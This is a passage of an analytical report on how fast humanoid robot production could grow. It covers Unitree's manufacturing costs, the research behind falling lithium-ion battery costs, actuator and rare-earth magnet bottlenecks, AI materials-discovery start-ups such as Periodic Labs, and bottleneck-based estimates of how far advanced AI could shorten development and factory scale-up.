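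The company's margin has since fallen too. ITHome's *宇树科技上市后首份财报公布* (2026) puts it at 54% for the first nine months of 2026, almost six percentage points lower than a year earlier, though the figure comes from the site's AI-generated summary. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that Chinese regulators are examining whether sales tied to state-backed projects reflect real commercial demand. If those sales don't, the next few doublings could take much longer.

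### What made Unitree's robots cheaper to build

Unitree's four-legged robots are better evidence of cheaper production, because the company was already selling thousands of them a year in 2022. The average cost of making one fell 46%, from about 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in the first nine months of 2025, while the average price fell only 30%.

Unitree sold about 2,400 of these robots in 2022 and a total of 30,600 by September 2025. If it had sold none before 2022, the learning rate would be about 15%. If it had already sold 3,000, the rate would be about 21%, because the same saving would have taken fewer doublings of total sales. The mix of models, which runs from large industrial robots to cheap consumer ones, also changed, so even this range is rough.

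Unitree's managers give three reasons for the lower costs. At an online investor event in August 2026, founder Wang Xingxing stressed that the company develops its own core parts (郑). Finance chief Wang Feng added better production methods and cheaper purchasing. Unitree makes its own motors, gearboxes and joint modules, so it doesn't pay a supplier's profit margin on them. It also uses some of the same parts in its humanoids and four-legged robots, so the humanoids benefited from the larger production volumes of the older four-legged robots.

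Automation can't explain much of the saving. Unitree spent about 50 million yuan, or 3% of its revenue, on equipment, software and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to a later version of its prospectus from May 2026. The company worked in rented buildings and had not yet built its planned factory with automated assembly lines.

This evidence shows no sign of a new material. Unitree says in its draft prospectus that it prefers mature parts in stable supply and that the prices of its main raw materials are generally steady. Steel, aluminium, copper and other basic materials made up only 1% of its purchases in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 48% for machined and cast parts, 25% for electronic components, and 22% for a category that includes wiring and batteries. The machined parts contain metal too, but Unitree pays mainly for the shaping. New materials could still have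 made a small contribution, because a supplier could have switched to a better steel or magnet without the prospectus mentioning it.

Another way to cut the price is to build a smaller robot. Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), compared with 85,000 yuan for the larger G1, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026). Comparable foreign robots cost between $30,000 and more than $130,000. A smaller robot needs less of almost everything, but it may be too weak for a warehouse even if it suits a university laboratory.

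### How chemistry made batteries cheaper

Ziegler and colleagues studied why the cost of lithium-ion cells fell. They compared the 18650, a type of cylindrical cell, in 1995–2000 and 2010–2015. They gathered figures from about 280 sources on the materials in each cell, the prices of those materials, production waste and factory size. They estimate that the cost per kilowatt-hour fell 74%, from about $810 to $210 in 2018 dollars.

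They then built an equation that calculates a cell's cost from these figures. The difficulty is that everything changed at once. Suppose a cathode material falls from $40 to $20 per kilogram, while the amount needed per kilowatt-hour falls from 2 kg to 1.5. The cost drops from $80 to $30, but it isn't obvious how to divide the $50 saving. Ziegler and colleagues use a logarithmic formula:

share of the saving = ln(old value ÷ new value) ÷ ln(old cost ÷ new cost)

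The lower price accounts for ln(2) ÷ ln(80 ÷ 30), or 71%, of the saving, and the smaller amount accounts for the other 29%. Shares calculated this way always add up to 100%.

Fitting more charge into the same cell accounted for 38% of the fall in cost, the largest share. The cathode of an 18650 cell could hold 1.7 amp-hours at first and 3.1 later. The steel can and much of the factory work cost about the same however much charge the cell held, so each amp-hour became cheaper. Lower prices for cathode materials accounted for another 18%, partly because makers replaced some of the expensive cobalt with nickel, manganese and aluminium.

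The researchers also sorted the savings by the kind of effort behind them:

| Cause | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 54% |
| Economies of scale, such as bigger factories and bulk buying | About 30% |
| Learning by doing on commercial production lines | 2% |
| Other, including metal prices | 14% |

Advances in chemistry and materials account for more than 90% of the research share, and so for about half of the whole decline. They include better ways of processing known materials, and the research share also covers work on pilot lines, so the result doesn't mean that newly discovered compounds halved the cost of batteries.

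Assigning the savings to causes took some judgement. The researchers split the savings from cheaper cathode materials equally between research, scale and other causes, because they couldn't separate their effects. When they tried other splits, research still came first in nearly every case. They defined learning by doing narrowly, which helps explain its 2% share.

Ziegler told MIT News that research was still the biggest contributor to falling costs over a period of roughly 20 years, starting five years after the batteries went on sale. But the data end in 2015, before car batteries reached their present scale. For solar panels, research contributed most until about 2001, and economies of scale contributed most after that. Batteries may have made the same shift since 2015.

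### Why robots may not follow batteries

Buyers pay for a battery by the energy it stores, so doubling the charge in a cell almost halves its cost per kilowatt-hour, even if the cell costs as much as before. They pay for a robot as a whole, so stronger magnets make it cheaper only if its maker can then use smaller motors, a smaller battery or a lighter frame.

Materials also make up a larger part of a battery's cost. In the later period, materials and bought-in hardware made up 80% of the cost of a cell. Unitree's materials made up 80% of its production costs too, but that figure mostly counts finished parts, and much of their price pays for cutting, grinding, winding and soldering.

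New materials could still matter more for robots than they have so far. Making one part a kilogram lighter allows other parts to be lighter too, and a robot that works twice as long between repairs costs its owner less per hour even at the same purchase price. Unitree plans to spend about 1.1 billion yuan from its share sale on its robots' bodies, including more powerful motors and lighter structures, and almost twice as much on AI models to control the robots.

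### The parts that stay expensive

McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to Hernández Dalas. Together with its estimate of 5 to 10% for batteries, this gives a rough parts list:

| Part | Share of parts cost | What keeps the cost up |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Precision gears and screws, bearings, magnets |
| Battery | 5–10% | Cells, casing and fire protection |
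| Everything else, including hands, sensors, computers and frame | 30–55% | Hands with many small joints and touch sensors |

The last row is the remainder. The shares vary a lot between robots because one maker may count the hand motors as actuators, and another may sell a robot without hands.

If actuators became half as expensive, the robot's parts would cost 20 to 30% less. Within the actuators, planetary roller screws will be harder to make cheaply than copper coils. Motor makers already wind coils at high speed for cars and appliances, but the screws depend on the scarce grinding machines that Bezold and colleagues describe.

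If grinding one screw takes an hour and each robot needs ten screws, a grinding machine that runs 6,000 hours a year can supply 600 robots. A factory making 100,000 robots a year would need 167 machines. Orders on that scale might persuade toolmakers to expand, but the screws would stay scarce until they did. Robot makers can avoid the screws by using rotary joints with planetary gears, though most still prefer strain-wave gears for arms.

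Hands are the clearest example of a humanoid part that is still expensive. The basic G1 doesn't include working hands, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can do skilled manual work. The most sophisticated hands cost more than $70,000, which is more than Unitree spends on making seven complete humanoids. Makers sell these hands in small numbers, and mass production could make them much cheaper, but small joints, tendons and touch sensors are difficult to assemble and wear out quickly.

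### Magnets and Chinese export licences

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in heat-resistant magnets, and for magnets that contain them. China announced much wider controls in October 2025, but a month later it suspended them for one year.

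A magnet shortage is a bigger risk to a robot maker than a rise in magnet prices. The company couldn't finish a robot if the export licence for its magnets didn't arrive, but even a large price rise would add little to the robot's cost. For example, if a humanoid costs $9,200 to make and contains 2 kg of magnets at $100 per kilogram, doubling the magnet price would make the robot about 2% more expensive.

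Chinese robot makers can buy magnets at home without export licences, and they are close to many suppliers of motors, gears and electronics. This helps explain why they ship most of the world's humanoids. A company elsewhere could use neodymium magnets made without heavy rare earths, since the April 2025 rules don't cover those magnets. It could eventually use magnets with no rare earths, although samples so far are weaker. It could also pay for new refineries and magnet factories outside China, which would take years to build.

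### What AI could do inside the factory

AI may help most with inspection. Suppose 2% of gearboxes have a hidden flaw and each robot has 31 gearboxes. About 47% of robots would contain at least one flawed gearbox. If cameras and vibration sensors, with software trained on earlier faults, caught nine out of ten flawed gearboxes before assembly, that share would fall to about 6%. The manufacturer would save on repairs and warranty claims, and could use cheaper suppliers whose quality varies more. But training the software would take many examples of real faults, which a new production line doesn't have.

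Process control means adjusting a machine while it works. As a grinding wheel wears down, software could measure each finished screw and correct the next cut. If this reduced grinding time from 60 minutes to 50, the factory in the earlier example would need 139 machines instead of 167. That would help a company expand when machines are scarce, even if each screw became only slightly cheaper.

The battery figures suggest that reducing waste alone won't greatly lower costs. Between the two periods that Ziegler and colleagues compared, the share of cathode material that ended up in cells rose from 89 to 92%. Even perfect production would have saved only another 8% of that material. Better yields throughout the factory accounted for 2% of the total fall in cost. Reducing waste would save more on a new product with a lot of scrap, but humanoid makers don't publish their scrap rates.

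Planning software can simulate a production line before anyone builds it and find the machine that would slow down the rest. Unitree's prospectus describes plans to connect data on production, stock and purchasing in its new factory, and to match output to orders. Such software could shorten the ramp-up by showing the company when to order scarce tools early, though the toolmaker would still take as long to deliver them.

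Direct labour was 8% of Unitree's production costs in the first nine months of 2025, and factory overheads were 12%. If AI halved both, a robot would cost 10% less to make. That is less than half the 24% drop in the average cost of Unitree's humanoids since 2024. Larger savings would have to come from purchased parts, so AI would also need to improve suppliers' factories or help engineers design robots with fewer and simpler parts.

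## What do the autonomous-science companies promise, and by when?

Companies that build AI-run laboratories promise to find new materials in months or weeks instead of years. Few name a date for a particular material, and the dates they give are for finding it, which happens years before they can sell it. By late 2026 they had raised large sums and built laboratories, but had shown little that would improve a robot. SES AI, a battery maker that wants to sell cells to robot companies, may be the exception.

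### Periodic Labs

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the GNoME crystal search at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs in California in 2025. They say they want to build an "AI scientist" that forms hypotheses and tests them in its own laboratory. The company started with $300 million from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt, according to Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025).

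Periodic was reportedly worth $1.3 billion after that round, according to Maini's *Periodic Labs*, a profile from the research arm of a venture capital firm. In March 2026 the company was reportedly negotiating another $500 million at a $7 billion valuation. Nobody had confirmed the deal by June, and a September update of the profile still lists $300 million in funding, along with 64 employees.

Periodic Labs' first laboratory makes powders. Robots mix known ingredients, heat them until they react and measure the result, much as A-Lab does in Berkeley. Cubuk compares the skill this takes to that of the coffee-making robots in airports. *Investing in Periodic Labs* (Midha, 2025) names superconductors, magnets and heat shields as targets. It also claims that Periodic "removes" the limit on how fast people can run experiments, but Midha's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led the $300 million funding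 round and has a financial interest in the company.

Periodic's main scientific goal is a superconductor that works at a higher temperature than today's. Superconductors carry current without resistance. The highest working temperature the founders cite at normal pressure is about 135 kelvin (−138 °C), almost 160 degrees below room temperature. Periodic calls the goal distant and gives no date. For comparison, the SuperC consortium of physicists, formed in 2023, aims to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033, according to Aalto University. It has found two new superconductors with the help of machine learning.

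A room-temperature superconductor could greatly reduce the heat that limits a robot's motors. But it would have to form a durable wire and keep working in the motor's magnetic field, and a powder that superconducts in a laboratory may do neither. New magnets would be useful to robot makers sooner.

Periodic's first model, Neon, came out in mid-September 2026. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Fedus, describes Neon as a model of about a trillion parameters, trained further on data from Periodic's laboratory to interpret X-ray patterns. Periodic says Neon beats GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at this task, but the company designed the benchmark and reported the score itself. Even if the score is right, Neon is a tool for identifying materials, and Periodic still has to show that it leads to a useful material.

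Periodic also helps chip manufacturers with heat dissipation, and Maini reports that it was already earning revenue by March 2026. That revenue shows that companies will pay for help with research, but they could do so even if Periodic never discovered a material.

### How learning from experiments differs from learning from text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its developers then train it to give better answers, often by having people choose between two responses. Fedus says training on these choices mostly teaches style and intent, because people may prefer a wrong answer. Mathematics and programming allow a stricter check, since a computer can verify a proof or run the code.

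Periodic wants experiments to provide that check for materials. The model proposes a recipe, the laboratory tries it, and the measured result becomes the reward. One common training rule, in simplified form, is:

adjustment ∝ result − average result

Suppose the model proposes four recipes for the same compound, and they turn 80%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the powder into the intended material. The average is 30%, so the adjustments are +50, −10, −20 and −20. The model becomes more likely to propose recipes like the first and less likely to propose recipes like the others.

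Failed experiments matter because published papers mostly leave them out. Suppose 20 teams bake a compound at 700 °C and four succeed, while five teams bake it at 900 °C and four succeed. If only the successes are published, the literature contains four at each temperature. A model trained only on those papers would rate the two temperatures equally, although baking works 20% of the time at 700 °C and 80% of the time at 900 °C.

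Fedus adds that two groups can get different results from the same experiment, and that papers leave out important details of how a material was made. Periodic therefore records the hypothesis and procedure along with the result. It once asked its scientists to wear cameras while they worked, which they disliked, and later switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

Experiments are slow. Radical AI, a competitor of Periodic, says it can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. At 25 a day, a million results would take 110 years, whereas a computer can check a million short calculations quickly. Periodic's model therefore also has to learn from text and physics simulations. The company adds its simulation and laboratory data during mid-training, before the final training with rewards.

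An experiment can also give a model the wrong reward. A model trained on A-Lab's first conclusions, for example, would have learned to mistake known compounds for new ones. Someone still has to read the X-ray pattern correctly, even if the result of an experiment is potentially "unambiguous", as Maini describes it. The need for correct readings makes Neon a sensible first product.

### The other start-ups

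Lila Sciences has raised more money than Periodic. The American investment company Flagship Pioneering started Lila in 2023, and by October 2025 it had raised about $550 million and was valued at over $1.3 billion. Lila says it is pursuing "scientific superintelligence" through automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials. That goal is so broad that it is hard to say when the company will have succeeded, and its interest in materials is too general to count as a plan for a robot part.

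Radical AI has a narrower target. Joseph Krause and Jorge Colindres founded it in New York in 2024 with Gerbrand Ceder, one of the scientists behind A-Lab. According to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the company raised $55 million in July 2025 and later a reported $60 million. Under a US Air Force contract, it is looking for high-entropy alloys, which combine several metals in similar amounts, for hypersonic flight. Robot legs don't need to withstand the heat of hypersonic flight, but the same laboratory could search for lighter or tougher alloys.

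Rock-Torcivia also repeats claims from the consultancy Cypris that AI could cut development from 10–20 years to one or two "in some cases", and that researchers who use AI discover 44% more materials. The 44% figure also appears in the doctoral student's paper that MIT disowned in 2025, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

CuspAI, which Chad Edwards and Max Welling founded in Cambridge, England, trains models to propose molecules and materials on request. It raised $100 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $520 million, a figure Fortune (2025) attributes to a single source. In July 2026 it raised another $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion, according to Under30CEO's *AI Materials Discovery*. The higher valuation doesn't show that the company's materials work.

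CuspAI aims to compress discovery "from years into weeks". Hyundai Motor Group, which controls Boston Dynamics, invested in CuspAI's 2025 funding round and is one of its more than 45 industrial partners. These ties give CuspAI a possible route to robot makers, but Hyundai also makes cars, which could use new materials in much larger quantities.

Orbital Industries, called Orbital Materials until 2026, is further along commercially. Jonathan Godwin, a former DeepMind researcher, co-founded the company, which has about 50 employees in London and San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that a new $50 million round will pay for wider deployment of Orbital's first two products, both for data centres. The company plans to serve other industries later.

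SES AI is the most relevant to robots. It is a publicly traded American battery company, founded by Qichao Hu, whose Molecular Universe platform searches for electrolyte molecules. In January 2025 it presented a cylindrical cell for humanoids and drones, which it described as "AI-enhanced". One of its scientists worked on Hong and colleagues' electrolyte search. That search's laboratory results are better evidence than a list of predicted molecules, but they don't show how SES AI's commercial cells would perform in a robot.

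The field is still attracting money. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist and an early investor in Periodic, has raised $1.2 billion for a company called Discovery Loop, according to UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion*. The company has run 5,000 automated improvement cycles so far, but these were on its own models and computing systems, so they are little evidence of how fast it could improve a physical material.

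### Google DeepMind and the US government

Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. It plans to connect the laboratory to its Gemini models and make and measure hundreds of materials a day, with superconductors among the targets. DeepMind has an obvious use for the laboratory, because most of the crystals predicted by its GNoME model are untested. It can also fund the work from Google's budget instead of raising money from new investors every year or two.

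The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is much larger. Led by Darío Gil, it connects the department's 17 national laboratories with supercomputers, universities and companies. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year for ten years. The target is hard to test because the result could depend on whether one counts papers, patents or products.

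The department announced the programme in autumn 2025 and has since begun to fund projects. Exabyte's *Mat3ra.com Selected for Three Projects* says the first round drew about 5,000 submissions. Exabyte, a software company, won a place in three projects. One of them uses AI agents to develop thin films for semiconductors. In October 2026 the department added a project on autonomous discovery of catalysts, led by SLAC, a national laboratory in California (SLAC, 2026). SLAC also has a role in longer projects on quantum materials and microelectronics. Any benefit from these projects for robot motors or batteries would be indirect.

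### What each venture has promised

| Venture | Promise | Date given | Evidence so far | Link to robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | An AI scientist and a better superconductor | None | Neon, with a self-reported score, and early customers | Magnets are among its targets |
| Lila Sciences | "Scientific superintelligence" | None | Automated laboratories | General materials research |
| Radical AI | New alloys, from discovery to manufacturing | None of its own | More than 25 alloys a day | Possible frames and gears |
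| CuspAI | Discovery in weeks instead of years | None for a product | Industrial partners | Hyundai is a partner |
| Orbital Industries | Materials for industry | First products now | Two products for data centres | None yet |
| SES AI | Better electrolytes and cells | Presented a robot cell in 2025 | Laboratory results and company claims | Direct |
| Google DeepMind | Hundreds of materials made a day | Laboratory to open in 2026 | – | Possible superconductors |
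| Genesis Mission | Twice the scientific productivity | Within a decade | Funded projects | Indirect |

A dash means there is no reported result from the laboratory itself.

Discovered Materials, a smaller San Francisco start-up that looks for materials for advanced chips, has set a deadline that outsiders could check. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that co-founder Advaith Sridhar expects to find industrially useful materials in less than a year, which means by late 2027. This date, too, is only for discovery, and a chipmaker would then have to test the material and fit it into its production process.

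The funding also suggests that these companies are mainly paying for discovery. Periodic, Lila, Radical AI, CuspAI and Orbital have raised about $1.6 billion in the rounds described here, if the report of Radical AI's second round is right. Northvolt raised almost ten times as much but failed to mass-produce a conventional battery. The start-ups could license their materials to established manufacturers instead of building factories, but those manufacturers would determine how quickly the materials went into production.

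### Too few experiments, or too little manufacturing?

The companies argue that materials science has been slow because people ran too few experiments and discarded what they learned from failures. Fedus says even a superintelligent program couldn't get beyond hypotheses if it had no way to test them. He points out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from decades of carefully collected data that materials science doesn't have. Midha says published values for formation enthalpy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound, vary so much that models trained on them predict poorly.

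This is a good explanation for the failures of earlier AI predictions. Most of the compounds that the Florida team tested didn't form as predicted, and a model trained on thousands of such failures might have produced a better list. Today's general models don't seem able to overcome the problem by reasoning either. Discovered Materials had several of them work for days on five open questions in materials science, and they made little progress.

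Sceptics reply that the slow part usually came after discovery. For iron nitride magnets, it included building Niron's factory, and for solid-state batteries, it included preventing cracks in the cells. Having more candidate materials wouldn't have solved either problem.

The companies can reasonably answer that a self-driving laboratory can search for better processes as well as better compounds. QuantumScape needed a better process when it looked for a faster way to bake its ceramic, and Radical AI says it wants to cover manufacturing too. But a robot that bakes a few grams of powder can't find the flaws that appear when a factory coats kilometres of foil, so the companies would need larger and more expensive equipment to find them.

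Fedus also says Periodic ran into an unexpected problem soon after it set up a small laboratory, when its scientists said they couldn't make sense of all the data. Running more experiments had moved the delay to analysis. AI can help with analysis, which supports Periodic's plan, but the next delay may be harder for AI to remove.

Which side is right probably depends on the material. Nobody has a room-temperature superconductor, so the first obstacle is discovering one. For batteries and magnets, chemists already have promising candidates, but these are hard to manufacture or fall short on one property. A new superconductor from Periodic would therefore be a great scientific result, but it wouldn't show that robot batteries will improve any faster.

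The companies would have a convincing result if, by the end of 2028, they made a magnet without rare earths that matched a good neodymium magnet in both remanence and coercivity. An outside laboratory would have to confirm the figures, and a motor maker would have to receive enough of the material to begin qualifying it. A full-sized battery cell that used a newly discovered electrolyte and passed a customer's tests would be just as convincing.

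The sceptics would look right if the ventures had announced thousands of new compounds by then but manufacturers were still qualifying only materials known before 2025. If a venture found an excellent magnet in six months, then spent 18 months failing to make it in bulk, the companies would be right about discovery and the sceptics about products. Failure to find a room-temperature superconductor in two years would be little evidence either way, because physicists have looked for one for decades.

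Periodic could test its claim about unrecorded failures much sooner. It could train one model on all its experiments and another on an equal number of only successful ones, then have each propose 100 recipes for the same new compounds. If 45 of the first model's recipes worked and 30 of the second's did, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

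## How much could far more capable AI shorten the whole path?

Far more capable AI might cut the path to a new battery chemistry from 15 years to about six, but only if companies also change how they test cells and build factories. Faster thinking alone would save less than three years. Companies could build more copies of an existing robot much sooner, because that requires no new discoveries. Forecasts of robot numbers therefore depend heavily on whether today's hardware is good enough to copy.

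### The limit on faster thinking

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a new battery chemistry takes 15 years from first idea to mass production, and discovery and design take three of them, so p is 0.2. If AI makes discovery and design ten times faster, they take 0.3 years and the whole path takes 12.3 years, a speed-up of 1.22 times. Even if they took no time at all, the other 12 years would remain. Doubling their speed would save 1.5 years, half of the most that AI could save by speeding up these two stages.

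In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies the formula to whole fields. He guesses that thinking and routine mathematical work make up about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, because companies still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and replace expensive fleets. Even perfect AI would then make progress in aviation only about 1.4 times as fast. He warns that these shares could change once AI becomes capable enough to alter the other steps.

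### Shrinking the other 12 years

Suppose the 12 years consist of seven years of building and testing cells in 14 six-month rounds, two years of qualification, and three years to build a factory and raise its output. The last two stages take five years, which is roughly what battery makers have recently needed, or expect to need, after settling on a design. The table applies one change after another, using invented but plausible numbers.

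| Change | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|
| None | 15 years |
| Thinking becomes ten times faster | 12.3 years |
| The laboratory tests more candidates at once, so 14 rounds become 10 | 10.3 years |
| AI learns more from each round, so 10 rounds become 7 | 8.8 years |
| Early prediction halves the length of each round | 7.1 years |
| The company starts the factory a year before the tests finish | 6.1 years |

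About three of the nine years saved come from extra test equipment and an early factory, which a rich company could pay for without better AI. The prediction step is the least certain. If the new cells fail in ways that show up only in long tests, each round will still take six months and the whole path will take 7.8 years.

Testing more candidates at once helps only when the tests don't depend on one another's results. A laboratory can try ten anode coatings side by side. But if the best coating reacts with the electrolyte, the search for a new electrolyte can't start until someone has discovered that reaction.

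A company can start selling a new battery cell sooner if it builds the factory before the cell has passed its tests, but it risks wasting money if the cell fails. Suppose the factory costs $500 million, the cell has a 60% chance of passing without a major change, and failure would waste half the money. The expected loss is 0.4 × $250 million, or $100 million. If building early adds a year of sales only when the cell passes, that year has to earn at least $167 million to justify the risk. If AI raised the chance of passing to 80%, about $63 million would be enough. Better predictions can therefore lead companies to build factories earlier, even though they don't make construction any faster. Governments can also take on the risk, as the United States did in 2020 when it paid for Covid vaccine doses before the trials had finished.

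### A chemistry, a motor and a copy

A new motor and gearbox made from known materials would take less time even without AI. Suppose it takes a year to design, a year to build six rounds of prototypes, 14 months to run the gears for 10,000 hours, and a year to set up production. With AI, the design might take five weeks, the prototypes might need only three rounds of a month each, and the company could set up production during the gear test. The total would fall from 50 months to about 18, including 14 for the gear test. Skipping that test would save only two more months, because setting up production would still take a year.

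Making more copies of an existing robot requires no new discoveries. Suppose a company spends three months planning a factory, a year building it and nine months raising its output. AI might cut the planning to days, the building to nine months and the ramp-up to four and a half months.

| Scenario | Today | Only the thinking is ten times faster | Other steps change too | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
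| New battery chemistry | 15 years | 12.3 years | 6.1 years | 2.5 |
| New motor from known materials | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 1.5 years | 2.7 |
| More copies of an existing design | 2.0 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 |

The copies gain the least from AI but arrive first. Where a company builds them may matter more than how capable its software is. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine if rushed, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

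Gearboxes would then become the tightest limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that the current supply of precision gearboxes would be enough for about 500,000 a year if all of it went to robots. Screws, servo motors and torque sensors would become a problem only above a million robots a year. Factory space is easier to find. Ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 people to build them.

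If demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They compare this with wartime production. American tank output grew 2.6-fold a year before the Second World War's demand shock and 4.5-fold a year after it, but synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, despite huge government spending. Their estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't yet help to build robots.

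### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, drops both assumptions. It describes three stages of growth: human workers directed by AI, then fully autonomous robot factories, and eventually nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything.

In the first stage, AI watches workers through phones they carry and suggests improvements. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Coaching could make average workers about as good as the best (2 times the output), better planning could make average firms as productive as the best (3 times), and office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce (2 times). The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

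This probably overstates the gain. The best firms may have better machines as well as better managers, and good advice wouldn't give other firms those machines. Twice as many workers would also need more tools.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers own about $5.40 of buildings and equipment for every $2.60 of value they add in a year, so they could in principle reproduce them in about two years. If AI management made the manufacturers two to four times as productive, the time would fall to a year or less. But most factories, such as bakeries, can't make machinery, however well they are run. The mines and power stations that supply the factories would also have to double.

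The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that replaced a $40,000-a-year labourer, worked day and night and was twice as productive as average would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this payback time because new factories take time to build, and because companies would have to recover much faster a cost they normally spread over ten years. They then shorten it to about a year or less because AI labour would be cheap.

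This second estimate assumes a robot that nobody has built, one that costs about as much as today's and does every physical task as well as a person. If weak hands and frequent repairs limited it to a quarter of the assumed work, it would take 20 months to pay for itself, before any allowance for new factories. Forethought presents the note as rough. The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year and one appendix ends with "a few years", whereas the latest doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

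After that, growth would accelerate as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold increase would take about 5.4 years, instead of ten at a constant growth rate.

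The case for the third stage comes from biology. Small creatures reproduce quickly, and fruit fly populations can double in days. This shows that physics allows fast reproduction, but it doesn't show when anyone could build a useful machine that does it.

### A million robots a month

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, puts dates on a similar scenario, in which AI far smarter than any person is running much of the American economy by mid-2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive bureaucratic rules, and AI instructs construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Converted factories produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. *AI 2027* puts the doubling time of the zones' economy at about a year, or less because the zones can buy from the ordinary economy.

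In the scenario, AI converts factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War, a rate Kokotajlo and Lifland call a very uncertain guess. They also point out that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes more than its own weight in cars each year. But much of that weight arrives as steel, batteries and other parts from suppliers, so the figure doesn't show how quickly a whole industry could reproduce itself. The scenario is close to what its authors consider the single most likely course, though their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later than the scenario's.

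Whether a million robots a month would be a big increase depends on the kind of robot. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, or nearly 3 million a month, and most are vacuum cleaners. A million humanoids a month would be 750 times the 2025 rate, and more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible even for the end of 2030, two years later.

### What intelligence can't hurry

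Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects very powerful AI soon but doesn't think it will remove physical delays. He argues that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains when something else is scarce, just as an air force without enough planes gains little from more pilots. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay, lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He names hardware and materials science under the first. Because many experiments have to follow one another, a project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

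Amodei expects AI to work around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a faster kind of experiment. Predicting a battery's life from its first 50 cycles is a modest example. He also thinks many discoveries in biology are independent, so more talented researchers could make them ten times as fast by working in parallel. Robot makers could likewise develop a battery, a gearbox and a hand at the same time, but each part would still have to go through its stages in order.

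In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stop near the level of the best humans. Much smarter AI might find shortcuts that nobody has imagined, which could greatly reduce the number of rounds in the battery example. It would do much less to shorten the final test, in which a customer wants to see that the finished cell lasts.

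The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to be slower still. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They divide progress into four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing a method, turning it into a product, early use, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan also points out that self-driving cars took decades, and he expects AI's transformative effects to take decades too.

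This argument applies mostly to how people adopt a technology, and less to how quickly a laboratory could improve a magnet. Some adoption could also be fast, though, because a company that badly needs workers might reorganise a warehouse within months. Narayanan and Kapoor also present their view partly as a recommendation, so their prediction could turn out wrong if governments chose to remove the barriers.

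In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes shortages that slow AI research, such as too little computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as factory build times and regulation. Smarter researchers can ease the shortages by getting more out of the same chips. The scenario deals with the obstacles through its special zones and converted factories. Waiving rules would remove the wait for permits and safety standards, but it wouldn't speed up durability tests.

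### Weak hands or poor control?

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the most specific case that robot bodies will hold AI back. Even perfect software could not make the robot hands it describes do everything a person can. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two of the robot hands have 17 and 94 sensors. An average man can lift 20 kg with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 kg and the Shadow hand 4 kg.

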